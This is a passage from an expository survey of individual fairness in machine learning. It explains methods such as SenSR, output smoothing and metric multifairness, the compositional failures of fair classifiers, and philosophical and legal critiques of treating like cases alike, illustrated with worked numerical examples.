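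The requirement limits averages, so it can leave some pairs in a set unprotected. If predictions range from −1 to 1, the average distance in a set is 0.02, and τ is 0.03, then the difference in treatment exceeds the distance by no more than 0.2 for at least three quarters of the pairs, but the rest have no individual limit.

In return, the learner needs few answers about the metric. The number needed grows with the logarithm of the number of comparison sets, so going from a thousand sets to a million only about doubles it. The answers can contain random errors as long as they are right on average. The metric can have any form, whereas most methods for learning a metric assume a Mahalanobis distance. Computing time is a bigger obstacle, because it grows in proportion to the number of sets unless their structure lets an algorithm find violations without checking each one.

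Small groups require more answers here too. A comparison set that makes up one in 1,000 of the sampled pairs needs ten times as many answers as one that makes up one in 100. However, *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* allows a regulator to choose which pairs to ask about, so the regulator can include more members of a small group. Rothblum and Yona's definition, by contrast, uses pairs drawn from the population as it is.

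Kim and colleagues can also correct an existing model's predictions for a fixed list of people. This needs only the answers about the metric, not the original training data, but the guarantee covers only the people on the list.

### Training against the worst nearby comparison

Neural networks are harder to analyse than linear models, and the first methods for them relied more on experiments. *Training individually fair ML models with Sensitive Subspace Robustness* (Yurochkin, Bower and Sun, 2019) draws on studies in which researchers change the names on résumés to see whether employers respond differently. Its method, SenSR, makes similar comparisons during training and searches for those on which the model does worst.

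SenSR uses a metric that ignores certain sensitive directions in the data, such as sex. Training then repeats four steps:

1. Take a small batch of people from the training data.
2. For each of them, search for a hypothetical person who is close under the metric but whose prediction fits the real person's label as badly as possible.
3. Compare the average squared distance to these hypothetical people with a fixed budget. If it is over the budget, penalise distance more heavily in the next search, and if it is under, less heavily.
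4. Adjust the model so that it does better on the hypothetical people.

A hypothetical person doesn't have to resemble anyone in the sample, so the search can find unfair treatment of people missing from it. But SenSR compares predictions with the training labels, not with each other, so it depends on those labels being correct.

Yurochkin and colleagues also provide a certificate, which is the difference between the model's average loss on the hypothetical people and on the real ones. They proved that this difference is about the same in a large sample as in the population, provided the learned metric is close to the true one, so a company can calculate it from its own data. As with metric multifairness, the model can treat a pair of people badly even when the average is good.

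Yurochkin, Bower and Sun tested their training method, SenSR, on Adult, an income dataset. They copied each person's record, changed only demographic details, and counted how often the prediction stayed the same. They also measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of two figures: the accuracy for people above the income threshold and the accuracy for people below it.

| Method | Balanced accuracy | Same answer for husband and wife | Same answer for all combinations of sex and race |
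|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 82.9% | 84.8% | 86.5% |
| Removing sensitive directions first | 82.7% | 86.8% | 100% |
| SenSR | 78.9% | 93.4% | 98.4% |

The second row is a sophisticated form of fairness through blindness. It removes sex, race and the combination of other features that best predicts sex. The model then makes no use of sex or race, but it still often treats a husband and a wife differently. SenSR greatly reduces this difference, even though nobody listed "husband" and "wife" as sensitive, but it lowers balanced accuracy by four percentage points.

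A second experiment used a network that rates words as positive or negative. With ordinary training, it rated typical white names 7.01 points higher than typical Black names on its internal scale. SenSR reduced the gap to 0.30 after learning the sensitive directions from a list of popular baby names in New York, and accuracy fell only from 95% to 94%. When the researchers supplied the exact names from the test instead, the gap fell to 0.11. But this second version's ratings of "Let's go get Italian food" and "Let's go get Mexican food" differed by 1.11 points, compared with 0.23 for the version trained on baby names and 4.10 for the ordinary network. Yurochkin and colleagues call this fairness over-fitting and warn that fairness on a specific list of comparisons may not extend to others.

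### Smoothing a finished model's outputs

Many companies can't afford to train a model from scratch and instead adapt one that somebody else trained. In *Post-processing for Individual Fairness*, Petersen, Yurochkin and colleagues (2021) therefore changed the model's outputs without changing the model.

Their method first builds a network that links similar people. If a metric is available, it links two people when their distance is below a threshold, and makes the link stronger the closer they are. Otherwise, a human judge can say which pairs to link. A computer then looks for new scores f that stay close to the model's scores ŷ but differ little between linked people. It minimises

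the sum over people of (fᵢ − ŷᵢ)² + λ × the sum over linked pairs of Wᵢⱼ × (fᵢ − fⱼ)²,

where Wᵢⱼ is the strength of the link and λ sets the amount of smoothing. For a large population, the computer keeps replacing each person's score with a weighted average of their original score and their neighbours' current scores, until the scores settle.

In Petersen and colleagues' example, a model shows an advertisement for a Python programming job to Charlie but not to Alice, who has the same qualifications. Suppose Charlie's score is 1, Alice's is 0, and their link has strength 1. With the smoothing strength λ set to 1, the new scores are 0.67 and 0.33. With λ = 4, they are 0.56 and 0.44. More smoothing brings the scores closer but never makes them equal, although the Lipschitz condition requires equal scores for two people at distance zero.

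The method scores a newcomer by averaging the model's score for that person with the finished scores of their neighbours. Everyone else's score stays the same. A newcomer who is unlike everyone already processed has no neighbours and keeps the model's original score.

Petersen and colleagues compared smoothing with an exact method that finds the scores closest to the originals that satisfy the Lipschitz condition for every pair. The exact method changed the scores so much that the results were poor. Smoothing reduced bias more and preserved more accuracy. On two large collections of text, it reduced individual biases in versions of the language model BERT while preserving accuracy.

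### Local scores and certificates

Zhao and Ng score each person by the gap between the prediction for that person and a weighted average of the predictions for their neighbours. This score can also serve as a penalty during training. In a 2026 comparison on the Adult dataset, they counted the people whose gap exceeded 0.005. SenSR left 50% of people above this limit, with a balanced accuracy of 76.7%, while one version of the new penalty left 18% above it, with a balanced accuracy of 73.7%. A penalty on differences between linked people, like the one Petersen and colleagues used, did almost exactly as well when built into training. SenSR did poorly partly because the test measures differences between neighbours, which the two penalties directly target and SenSR doesn't.

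The score identifies people who may have received an inconsistent prediction, but people without neighbours automatically get a perfect score. Zhao and Ng therefore report separately how many people have neighbours. A person's score can also change when the comparison group changes, even if the prediction stays the same.

Verification methods try to prove that a trained neural network is fair across whole ranges of possible inputs, so they don't depend on a sample in this way. They usually divide the ranges into regions and bound the network's outputs in each. *Correct-By-Construction* (2025) distinguishes local fairness, which often covers the regions around given inputs, from global fairness, which covers every possible input. A global proof therefore includes people outside the sample. Verification doesn't make an unfair network fairer, so *Correct-By-Construction* aims to build the certified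 guarantee into training.

The fairness property being proved is narrower than the one in the 2012 framework, though. It mainly requires that sensitive features such as gender or race don't influence the predictions. A network that never receives those features satisfies this automatically, even if it relies heavily on proxies for them.

### When each model sets its own tolerance

Comparing methods also requires a shared tolerance, the largest difference in predictions that doesn't count as a violation. *Is Fairness Truly Fair?* (Ding, Song and colleagues, 2026) studies models that predict several things at once, such as a hospital patient's risk of death and length of stay. Researchers often derive the tolerance from distances inside the model they are testing. A model that spreads its internal representations further apart gets a looser test, so it can appear fairer without treating people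 more alike.

On MIMIC-III, a database of hospital records, the average tolerance ranged from 0.275 for one training method to 0.416 for another. If two predictions differ by 0.5, the difference exceeds the first tolerance by 0.225 but the second by only 0.084. On another hospital database, a method called CATS moved from last of seven methods to first when Ding and colleagues applied the same tolerance to all seven.

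They also found that a fixed penalty for unfairness makes training unreliable, because it may have no effect or overwhelm the main task. Their method raises the penalty when violations exceed a target rate and lowers it when they fall below that rate. On MIMIC-III, this gave an average excess of 0.224, compared with 0.255 for a range of fixed penalties. GradNorm, which balances the prediction tasks but has no fairness penalty, did better still with 0.193, although it was less accurate on its worst task.

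These figures support a fixed tolerance, but they are weaker evidence about individual fairness. The test compares predictions for randomly drawn patients across different tasks, without checking whether the patients are similar.

### Asking a language model to be consistent

Users can ask a large language model in plain words to treat similar cases alike. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Metric-Fair Prompting*, using 1,273 multiple-choice medical exam questions from MedQA. Their procedure pairs each question with the one most similar to it, as measured by a separate language model. The prompt contains both questions, with instructions to give similar cases similar answers and to rely on clinical facts instead of sensitive attributes. The model then scores each option, reconsiders close calls in light of the other question, and answers both. If a question appears in several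 pairs and gets conflicting answers, the model is prompted again to review them, and the more confident answer usually stands.

With this procedure, the accuracy of the language model Qwen3-14B rose from 68% to 84%. It isn't clear how much of this gain came from the fairness instruction, because the procedure also gave the model a related question, more detailed guidance and sometimes a second attempt. More importantly, Wang and colleagues report only accuracy and did not measure how often similar patients received similar answers. Nothing ensures that the model follows the instruction. Similar wording is also an unreliable sign of medical similarity, since one different test result can change the correct answer.

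### Fair classifiers that are unfair together

A perfectly fair classifier can still be part of an unfair system. Dwork and Ilvento give an example with college admissions. One student has a qualification of 0.5 and another has 0.01, so the metric puts them 0.49 apart. Two colleges each admit students with a probability equal to their qualification. Each college satisfies the Lipschitz condition exactly, but what matters most to a student is getting into at least one college. The chance of this is 1 − 0.5², or 0.75, for the stronger student and 1 − 0.99², or about 0.02, for the weaker one. The gap between them is now about 0.73, well above the permitted 0.49.

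With enough applications, both students' chances of getting in somewhere approach 1 and the gap closes again, but this can take more applications than most students make. If one student has a 0.5 chance at each college and the other has a 0.1 chance, the overall gap exceeds the limit for any number of colleges from two to eight. The problem doesn't arise if every college gives every applicant at least a 50% chance. Equally qualified students can have very different overall chances if they apply to different numbers of colleges.

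Requiring two approvals can also create unfairness. For example, a university might admit ten equally qualified students, two of whom can already pay and eight of whom need financial aid. The aid office gives all ten the same chance of a full package, which seems fair on its own. But the two who can pay can attend either way, while the other eight can attend only if they win the aid lottery.

Competition between advertisers can be worse, because it can treat people differently even when they are identical under the metric. Suppose two women are equally qualified for a job, and the employer bids to show each of them its job advertisement with probability 0.8. A seller of household goods bids for the first woman, a new mother, with probability 0.6 and for the second with probability 0.1, which its own metric allows. Only one advertisement can be shown, and the seller wins whenever both bid.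 The mother sees the job advertisement with probability 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, and the other woman with probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Dwork and Ilvento proved that for almost any two tasks, some pair of separately fair classifiers fails in this way, whatever rule decides between competing bids.

They also offer a simple remedy, which is to choose the advertiser at random before looking at the person, and then run only that advertiser's classifier. If each advertiser has a 50% chance, both women see the job advertisement with probability 0.4. But the space stays empty more often. The mother now sees an advertisement 70% of the time instead of 92%, and the other woman 45% instead of 82%.

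Statistical parity between men and women can't replace this remedy. An employer that notices it is reaching too few women might bid more for women in general. It would then reach more women without children but still lose mothers to the seller of household goods, so the overall rates for men and women could match while mothers remained excluded. The employer may not be allowed to record who has children.

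*The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (Chouldechova and Roth, 2018) contrasts these results with differential privacy. Under differential privacy, privacy losses add up predictably, so engineers can build complicated private systems from simple parts. Existing definitions of fairness generally don't allow that, so Dwork and Ilvento conclude that testing each classifier separately can't show whether the whole system is fair.

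The order in which people apply can have a similar effect. If a company considers candidates one at a time until it has filled its vacancies, friends of its employees may hear about the jobs first and take them all. When the company knows all the candidates in advance, it can put them in random order and apply a fair classifier to each in turn until the vacancies are filled. But Dwork and Ilvento proved that no method of selecting a fixed number of people satisfies the condition if the company doesn't know how many will apply and they may arrive in the worst possible order.

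## Is treating like cases alike enough for fairness?

The Lipschitz condition is a mathematical version of an idea at least as old as Aristotle. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he describes a just distribution as one in which the ratio between two people's shares equals the ratio between their worth, so someone of twice the worth gets twice as much. He says quarrels arise when equals receive unequal shares or unequals receive equal ones.

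Aristotle adds that everyone agrees shares should follow worth of some kind, but people measure worth differently. Democrats go by free birth, oligarchs by wealth, and supporters of aristocracy by virtue. In the *Politics*, he uses flutes to show how to choose between such standards. If several players are equally skilled, the better-born ones have no claim to better flutes, because birth doesn't improve their playing.

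Dwork and colleagues kept only the half of Aristotle's principle that requires treating like cases alike. Their condition allows very different people to get the same chances, which Aristotle counts as a second kind of injustice.

### The charge of emptiness

In *Some Beliefs About Justice*, Frankena (1966) accepts that justice requires treating like cases alike but denies that this is enough. Rules have the form "Treat every case of kind X in manner Y", and a society can follow its rules without exception and still be "an epitome of injustice". Its rules may sort people by the wrong features, or sort them sensibly but require treating them badly.

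Deciding which cases are alike is harder than it sounds. In *On Treating Unlike Cases Alike*, the law professor Schauer points out that any two things share some properties and differ in others, so one can call any pair alike or unlike. He thinks people mostly ascribe likeness to cases rather than discover it. For example, an excellent student and one who barely passes get the same grade in a pass/fail course. There may be good reasons for this, but nobody has found their work equally good.

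Another law professor, Westen, went further in *The Empty Idea of Equality* (1982). Westen argued that applying the principle requires outside values to determine who is alike, and that anyone who has those values no longer needs the principle. Burton, in *Comment on "Empty Ideas"*, quotes Westen's claim that statements of equality "collapse into" simpler statements of rights. Westen concluded that people should give up the rhetoric of equality.

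The emptiness charge has an exact counterpart in the mathematics. Take any classifier M, however vicious, and define the distance between two people as the difference in how M treats them:

d(x, y) = D(Mx, My).

This distance meets every requirement of the 2012 definition, and M complies with it exactly. If a vendor could choose any metric after building the classifier, the Lipschitz condition would therefore rule out no classifier. Dwork and colleagues avoid this by having someone other than the vendor supply the metric and by making it public.

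Westen's second claim, that the principle is superfluous once the values are known, is less convincing here. In the earlier loan example, the distances between Ann, Ben and Cara don't determine what chance of a loan Ann should have. The lender complies if it gives them chances of 0.4, 0.3 and 0, or 1, 0.9 and 0.6. What Ann may receive depends on what the other two receive. Westen could call this a right to a chance within 0.1 of Ben's, but that right is still a comparison. So the condition adds something to the metric, but because it only compares people, it can't rule out bad treatment that they all share.

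### When everyone does equally badly

Fleisher uses this weakness to argue that fairness cannot simply mean treating similar people similarly. A system that advises a college to refuse every applicant treats similar people similarly, but it is unfair to applicants who could have succeeded there.

Fleisher's second example is a system that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. It starts out fair, and then its creators raise everyone's score by the same large amount for no reason. Two defendants who scored 0.2 and 0.3 might now score 0.6 and 0.7. The gap is still 0.1, so the system still satisfies the principle under total variation. Any arbitrary change that harms everyone equally will produce another counterexample.

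This change would violate Aristotle's proportion, because the ratio between the two scores falls from 1.5 to about 1.2. Doubling both scores, to 0.4 and 0.6, would satisfy it, because the ratio stays the same. But the doubling would violate the Lipschitz condition if the two defendants were only 0.1 apart, because their scores would differ by 0.2.

A defender could answer that these systems are unjust but not unfair. Michelson (2023), in *Developing a Philosophical Framework for Fair Machine Learning*, borrows a distinction from the philosopher Joel Feinberg that would support this answer. A comparative harm, such as discrimination, exists only relative to how others fare, while a noncomparative harm leaves someone below some baseline of well-being. Michelson's example of a noncomparative harm is pricing algorithms that learn to keep prices high without any agreement between sellers. They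 harm every customer, but a measure of disparities between groups may not detect the harm. If "fairness" covers only comparative harms, refusing everyone is a different kind of wrong.

This reply defends the definition by narrowing it, and even then the defense doesn't entirely succeed. If the college refuses both a strong applicant and a hopeless one, the strong applicant also has a comparative complaint, the one Aristotle described, that unequal people received equal shares.

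A more practical reply is that Dwork and colleagues never used the condition alone. They made it a constraint on a vendor who is trying to minimise a loss, and a college that wants good students loses by refusing them all. However, this protects people only if the vendor's interests coincide with theirs. Suppose an agency counts crimes by released defendants as losses but does not count needless detention. It minimises its loss by detaining everyone, which also satisfies the condition. Even the lender in the loan example, which wanted two of its three applicants, did best under the relative measure by refusing all three. Someone would have to examine the loss function as well as the metric, and the 2012 framework leaves the loss function to the vendor.

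The insufficiency argument shows that the condition fails as a definition of fairness, but fairness may still require similar treatment among other things. This requirement can still expose wrongs. In another of Fleisher's examples, two college applicants have similar grades and test scores and come from the same high school, but one has a less wealthy family. The metric ignores wealth and puts them about 0.01 apart. A system that has learned from past admissions gives the wealthier applicant a score of 0.9 and the other 0.7, a gap about 0.19 larger than the condition allows. Someone who judges that family wealth shouldn't count can find this violation without a theory of what either applicant deserves.

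### The judgement inside the metric

Fleisher's next objection concerns that judgement. It has three steps:

1. Nobody can apply the condition without first deciding which differences between people count.
2. A morally bad system and a much better one can both satisfy it, each under a suitable metric.
3. The moral difference between the two systems therefore comes from the choice of metric, and the condition can't define fairness because it relies on earlier judgements about what is fair.

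Fleisher supports the second step with an example of two universities that both want students who will succeed. The first trains a system on its past decisions, which favoured white applicants. The system learns the same preference, and its predictions are accurate because racism on campus holds Black students back. The second university adds points to Black applicants' SAT scores, since the test may be biased and these applicants usually have less access to test preparation. Its system learns to admit more Black applicants.

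Whether an admissions rule counts as fair depends on the metric. Suppose two universities each give applicants a chance of admission that rises steadily from 0 at an SAT score of 1000 to 1 at 1500. The first university in effect subtracts 150 points from Black applicants' scores before calculating that chance, and the second adds 150.

| Applicant | First university | Second university |
|---|---|---|
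| White, SAT 1400 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Black, SAT 1400 | 0.5 | 1 |
| White, SAT 1250 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Black, SAT 1250 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Suppose a difference of 500 points counts as a distance of 1. If the metric uses unadjusted scores, both universities violate the condition, because each gives different chances to people with the same score. If the metric adds 150 points to Black applicants' scores, the second university complies but the first doesn't. The white applicant with 1400 and the Black applicant with 1250, for example, are then at distance 0, but their chances at the first university are 0.8 and 0.2. If the metric subtracts 150 points instead, the first university complies but the second doesn't.

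An engineer with no bad intentions could arrive at something like the metric that subtracts points by measuring similarity as expected success at the first university, because the hostile campus lowers Black students' results. Frankena gives a reason to reject such a metric. He argues that wealth can't be the most basic standard for distributing other things, because society has already distributed wealth, justly or unjustly, and that merit is a fair standard only if everyone has had an equal chance to achieve it. The first university's Black students haven't had that chance. This is a good argument, but it comes from a theory of justice, not from the Lipschitz condition, so it supports Fleisher's point.

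In *The Flawed Foundations of Fair Machine Learning* (2023), Poe and El Mestari agree that the condition is a tool for implementing fairness once someone has defined it. They also argue that the field's fairness metrics contain only one conception of fairness, similar outcomes for different groups. That doesn't follow from the condition's failure to define fairness, because a metric could instead be based on a view about merit, need or effort, and group outcomes could remain unequal under it.

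Dwork and colleagues have a partial answer, since they openly treated the choice of metric as a moral decision for society and cited the political philosopher John Rawls. *Providing a Philosophical Critique and Guidance of Fairness Metrics* (Cerbone, 2021) explains how Rawls might help with the circularity. In an early paper, Rawls imagined people agreeing on rules by which they would all later be judged. If everyone subject to an algorithm has agreed to its metric, they have some reason to accept its results. Similarity then rests on their agreement rather than on a prior definition of fairness.

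The agreement has to be fair, though. A white majority at the first university might vote for the metric that subtracts points. In his later theory, Rawls deals with this problem by asking what people would choose behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing their position in society. Someone who might turn out to be a Black applicant would have good reason to reject the subtraction. But this approach again relies on a moral theory to choose the metric.

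Publishing the metric still has practical value. A system trained on old decisions can mark down Black applicants without anyone saying so. To defend that system under the 2012 framework, the first university would have to publish a metric that takes 150 points from Black applicants because of their race.

Another reply, which Fleisher finds promising, is that a metric usefully collects moral judgements people have already made. An admissions office can decide once how much to count grades, test preparation and family wealth, and a computer can then check every pair of applicants against that decision. If the office's judgements are biased, the computer will apply that bias to every pair.

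### Values that share no scale

Collecting judgements in this way works only if they fit together into a metric, and Fleisher argues that sometimes they can't. Two values are incommensurable if no common measure applies to both. Philosophers often look for incommensurable values in hard choices that a small bonus doesn't settle. Fleisher's example is Adele, who can't decide between working for a charity and becoming an assistant professor. If the two jobs were exactly equal in value, an extra $20 for becoming a professor should settle her choice. It seems reasonable for Adele to remain undecided even with the extra $20, so the jobs can't have been exactly equal.

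An admissions committee faces a similar choice between Bridget and Claire. Both have a grade average of 3.8 and an SAT score of 1300. Bridget has volunteered for charity, and Claire has won science competitions. The committee can't decide. Claire then retakes the SAT and gets 1320, but the committee still can't decide.

Fleisher infers that Bridget's distance is about zero from both Claire with 1300 and Claire with 1320. But Claire with 1320 is clearly a better applicant than Claire with 1300, so the distance between those two must be much larger. This breaks the triangle inequality, because the distance between the two versions of Claire would be greater than the sum of their distances from Bridget. Fleisher concludes that no accurate metric exists for such a task.

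This conclusion seems too strong. Being unable to rank two people doesn't make them similar. A metric could measure the distance between applicants on a graph of community service against academic achievement. Bridget might then be about 0.3 from either version of Claire, with the two versions 0.04 apart, which satisfies the triangle inequality. The example shows that no single score for quality can represent the committee's values, but a distance doesn't have to be a difference in quality.

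A drawback of the map is that it would allow the college to give Claire a 90% chance and Bridget a 60% chance even though it can't call Claire the better applicant. The committee might object that applicants it can't rank should get nearly equal chances. A metric can still ensure this in Fleisher's example by setting all three distances to 0.04. Claire is clearly a better applicant with 1320 than with 1300, but she needn't be much better, so the distance between the two can be small.

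The difficulty becomes serious when the committee is undecided over a wider range of scores. Suppose it can't rank Bridget against Claire whether Claire has 1300 or 1400, and it believes that applicants it can't rank should have exactly equal chances. If Bridget's chance is 0.5, Claire's must be 0.5 with either score, so an extra 100 points don't improve her chance. Dropping the triangle inequality from the metric, as the 2012 definition permits, doesn't help, because Claire's chance must still equal Bridget's with either score. The same problem would arise for anyone who turns such judgements into numerical chances, with or without a metric.

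Fleisher suggests replacing the metric with a partial ranking of how similar people are, but acknowledges that this would set less precise limits on how people are treated. It would also have to tie Bridget with both versions of Claire, although one version is better than the other. Aristotle offered a simpler solution, arguing that a claim to political office can't rest on height because nobody can say how much height equals a given amount of virtue. That works when one of the values is irrelevant, but a college may reasonably care about both service and science.

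### Lines that the law has to draw

The objections so far suggest that the condition requires too little, but Benjamin Johnson and Richard Jordan object that it can also require too much. They formalised the rule that like cases should be treated alike, using a distance between cases much like the one in the 2012 framework. A draft by Johnson (2018), *Should Like Cases Be Decided Alike?*, called the rule "always either unhelpful or pernicious". The version that Johnson and Jordan (2025) published under the same title argues instead that the rule isn't vacuous, because one can derive Aristotle's proportionality from it, but that it decides far more cases than people would want, often in ways that most philosophers and legal theorists would find untenable. Fleisher reports that the rule forbids sharp cut-offs such as a minimum driving age.

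Suppose people can get a driving licence at 17, and a metric counts each year of age as a distance of 0.1. Two people born a day apart are at a distance of about 0.0003, but on the older one's 17th birthday only that person is allowed a licence, a difference in treatment of 1. To satisfy the principle under total variation, the government would have to raise the chance of a licence gradually over at least ten years, perhaps from 0 at age 12 to 1 at age 22. One in ten 13-year-olds would then be allowed to drive. Under the relative measure, a five-year-old's chance of a licence would have to be at least 13.5% of a 25-year-old's, because they are at distance 2.

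A steeper metric, which puts people of different ages further apart, would shorten the lottery. To confine the lottery to a single day, the metric would have to put people born a day apart at distance 1, the maximum total variation distance. That would satisfy the condition by building the cut-off into the metric, even though nobody believes that a day makes so much difference to someone's driving.

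A better reply is that the condition correctly identifies an unfairness that the law has reasons to accept. Borden, in *Quantitative Model for Measuring Line-Drawing Inequity*, holds that legal lines cause inequity because they treat similarly situated people differently, and proposes a way to measure that inequity. Berg, in *Bright Lines in Juvenile Justice*, discusses US Supreme Court decisions that use age to limit the punishment of juveniles. Age is an imperfect proxy for culpability, so the rule guarantees that some juveniles receive less punishment than they deserve. But fixed rules can make the law more predictable and leave officials less room for favouritism.

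People also object to some lotteries. Cerbone describes a puzzle that Dwork raised about ten sentencing cases and five prison beds. People reject choosing five of the felons at random for prison, but they accept putting the cases in random order, sending the first five to prison, and releasing the rest because the prison is full. Each felon has a 50% chance of prison either way, so the two procedures are equivalent under the Lipschitz condition. So replacing a legal cutoff with gradually rising chances doesn't guarantee that people will find the result fairer.

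If a driving age can be justified, treating similar people similarly can't be the absolute requirement that the 2012 framework makes it. It is closer to Frankena's version, in which treating similar people differently is unjust at first sight and needs a defence. The principle is then a test of consistency, and its moral content comes from the similarity metric. Fleisher would count a clear failure as evidence of unfairness, and a pass as evidence of fairness that other findings can override, at least where the relevant values can be measured on the same scale.

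Poe and El Mestari point out that one can run the same test on the training data. If two people have the same relevant features but opposite labels, someone may have recorded an outcome wrongly or left out a feature that explains the difference. But if everyone with those features has the same wrong label, the records are consistent and the test does not detect the error.

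## Why does knowing about a bias not repair it?

An engineer can know that a classifier serves a group worse and still lack the data to classify its members well. Data can represent a group poorly in three ways. The past cases may include too few of its members, the same entry in a file may mean something different for members of that group, or the labels may be wrong, as when the records list capable people as failures. Even if a regulator publishes a correct similarity metric, there may be no useful classifier that satisfies it.

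### A score that means the opposite

In the 2014 essay *How big data is unfair*, Moritz Hardt, one of the five computer scientists behind the 2012 framework, gives an example of a feature that fits some groups badly. A social network tries to tell real user names from fake ones. Among white Americans, a rare name is a typical sign of a fake profile, but in some ethnic groups real names are far more diverse, so the same sign is misleading. Hardt adds that an overall error rate of 5% can hide such a problem, because the classifier may be right about all other names and no better than a coin toss on names from these groups.

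A more extreme case, with made-up numbers, shows how much each kind of awareness can fix. Of 1,000 applicants, 950 belong to the majority and 50 to a minority, and half of each group is qualified. The employer sees only a high or low score for each applicant. Qualified people have high scores in the majority but low scores in the minority.

If the employer accepts everyone with a high score, it is right about all 950 people in the majority and wrong about all 50 in the minority. No rule based on the score alone has an overall error rate below this 5%, since 475 of the 500 high scorers are qualified and 475 of the 500 low scorers are not. The rule satisfies statistical parity because it accepts half of each group, but it violates equal opportunity because it accepts every qualified person in the majority and none in the minority.

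Suppose the employer discovers this. It can change only the chance p of accepting a high scorer and the chance q of accepting a low scorer. The majority's error rate is ½(1 − p) + ½q, and the minority's is ½p + ½(1 − q). These always add up to 1, so lowering the minority's error rate by one percentage point raises the majority's by one point, and the majority has 19 times as many people. The error rates are equal only when both are 50%.

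A similarity metric built from the scores puts people with the same score at distance 0 and everyone else at distance 1. The employer's rule complies with this metric. The correct metric puts two people at distance 0 if both are qualified or both are unqualified. The employer's rule violates it, because qualified people in the two groups are at distance 0 but the rule gives them chances of 1 and 0. However, a rule that uses only scores can comply with the correct metric only if p equals q, in which case it treats everyone alike and errs on half of all applicants.

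The original rule may even satisfy a looser condition, despite the fault. Only 4.75% of randomly drawn pairs break the correct metric's limit, so the rule would pass Rothblum and Yona's test if the regulator allowed 5% of pairs to fail.

If the employer also knows who belongs to the minority, it can accept the majority's high scorers and the minority's low scorers and make no errors.

| Rule | Majority errors | Minority errors | Overall error | Complies with score metric | Complies with correct metric |
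|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept high scorers | 0 of 950 | 50 of 50 | 5% | Yes | No |
| Accept everyone | 475 of 950 | 25 of 50 | 50% | Yes | Yes |
| Accept the majority's high scorers only | 0 of 950 | 25 of 50 | 2.5% | No | No |
| Reverse the score for the minority | 0 of 950 | 0 of 50 | 0% | No | Yes |

Under the metric built from scores, people with the same score must be treated alike. The perfect rule treats some of them differently, so a regulator who enforced that metric would prohibit the rule that repairs the bias.

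Adding a column for group membership doesn't by itself produce the perfect rule. Logistic regression, a standard method that adds up weighted features, would give membership a weight of exactly zero here, even with correct labels for all 1,000 people. Half of each group is qualified, so membership alone doesn't help predict who is. A linear rule with the fewest possible errors could reach an error rate of 2.5%, for instance by refusing the entire minority, as in the table's third row. The perfect rule requires a model in which the meaning of the score can depend on the group. Hardt warns that such models can be much harder to train, since no efficient algorithm was known for learning an arbitrary combination of two linear classifiers.

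The example shows that group membership can be essential, but not that using it always helps. Höltgen and Oliver (2025) argue in *Reconsidering Fairness Through Unawareness From the Perspective of Model Multiplicity* that leaving it out can reduce discrimination.

### Scarcity, bad features and wrong labels

Someone also has to discover that the score is reversed, which takes correctly labelled examples from the minority. A few would be enough if the score were perfectly reversed, but real patterns are noisier. Suppose only 70% of the minority's low scorers are qualified. A random sample of 200 people contains about ten members of the minority, perhaps five of them with low scores. There is a 16% chance that most of those five are unqualified, which would lead the engineer to the wrong rule. The same sample contains about 95 low scorers from the majority, so a similar mistake about them is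 very unlikely.

The minority's small size also affects a learned metric. Only one random pair in 400 consists of two minority members, so judges who compare random pairs provide almost no information about distances within that group.

Hardt thinks scarcity is difficult to correct, because any method that gets a better model out of less data would improve the majority's model too. But scarcity does little harm when the same patterns hold in both groups. If high scores indicated qualification in both groups, a model trained on the 950 majority examples would work well for the minority too.

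More examples don't help if the features carry no information. Suppose the minority's scores were unrelated to qualification. Even with group membership and unlimited correct labels, the employer could only guess about the minority, so it would get half of them wrong, or 2.5% of all applicants. Imposing the correct metric would then make matters worse for everybody else. A qualified and an unqualified member of the minority can have identical files, so they must get the same chance. The metric also requires each of them to get the same chance as equally qualified members of the majority, so the only compliant rule again treats all 1,000 applicants alike.

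In that situation the employer needs a different feature. *Fairness in Information Access Systems* (Ekstrand, Das and colleagues, 2022) describes how the US mortgage company Fannie Mae decided only in September 2021 to count on-time rent payments, as well as loan repayments, as evidence of creditworthiness. Loan records alone leave out people who have had little need to borrow or who object to borrowing on religious grounds. A regulator could have published a metric that placed reliable tenants close to reliable borrowers, but a lender with only loan records could not have told which applicants were reliable tenants.

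Wrong labels are harder to notice. Suppose the employer's records come from managers who knew nothing of the minority's culture and marked every high scorer as qualified. A classifier trained on these records accepts the high scorers, so it appears to make no errors in either group and to satisfy equal opportunity. Adding group membership as an input changes nothing. A metric learned from the same labels puts the minority's qualified people at distance 0 from the majority's unqualified people. More records of this kind only make the wrong conclusion look better supported.

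Dwork gave a similar example in a New York Times interview, *Algorithms and Bias* (Miller, 2015), in which a university applies machine learning to decades of its own admission and rejection records. "Algorithms do not automatically eliminate bias," she said. Barocas and Selbst (2014) also warn in *Big Data's Disparate Impact* that algorithms can inherit the prejudices of earlier decision makers from flawed data.

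*Recovering from Biased Data* (2019) proves that training with an equal opportunity constraint can recover the best classifier despite wrong labels or missing examples, provided the data fits one of several models of how these errors arise. An engineer may not be able to confirm that it does.

### Real traits and recorded features

Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, describe the gap between people and their records using three spaces. The construct space contains people's real traits and the correct distances between them. The observed space contains what an institution has recorded, and the decision space contains the outcomes. If a college wants students with grit, for example, the observed space might contain only a survey score.

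The distortion between two spaces is the largest amount by which any pair's distance changes from one to the other. Friedler and colleagues call the assumption that the distortion between real traits and records is very small "what you see is what you get". If the distortion is 0.01, a classifier that satisfies the Lipschitz condition for recorded distances also satisfies it for real distances, to within 0.01. In the example with the reversed score, the distortion is 1, because two qualified people from different groups are at distance 0 in reality and 1 on record. An employer can therefore satisfy the condition for recorded distances and still treat people who are really alike in completely different ways.

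Friedler and colleagues' alternative assumption, "we're all equal", is that the groups have nearly the same distribution of real traits, as measured by the Earthmover distance. If the records still differ between groups, the recording process must have distorted them, which they call structural bias. They cite research finding that the SAT's verbal questions work differently for African-American students, which puts the scores' validity for that group in doubt. Someone can also adopt the assumption without believing it literally, if they think any real differences come from circumstances outside people's control and shouldn't count.

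Nobody can tell from the records alone whether they are accurate or whether the groups are really equal, because the real traits aren't in them. Yet the choice between these assumptions determines which method is suitable. Friedler and colleagues proved that individual fairness methods work when records are accurate, and that methods based on equal group outcomes prevent discrimination when the groups are really equal. They conclude that no method can guarantee fairness to individuals under structural bias.

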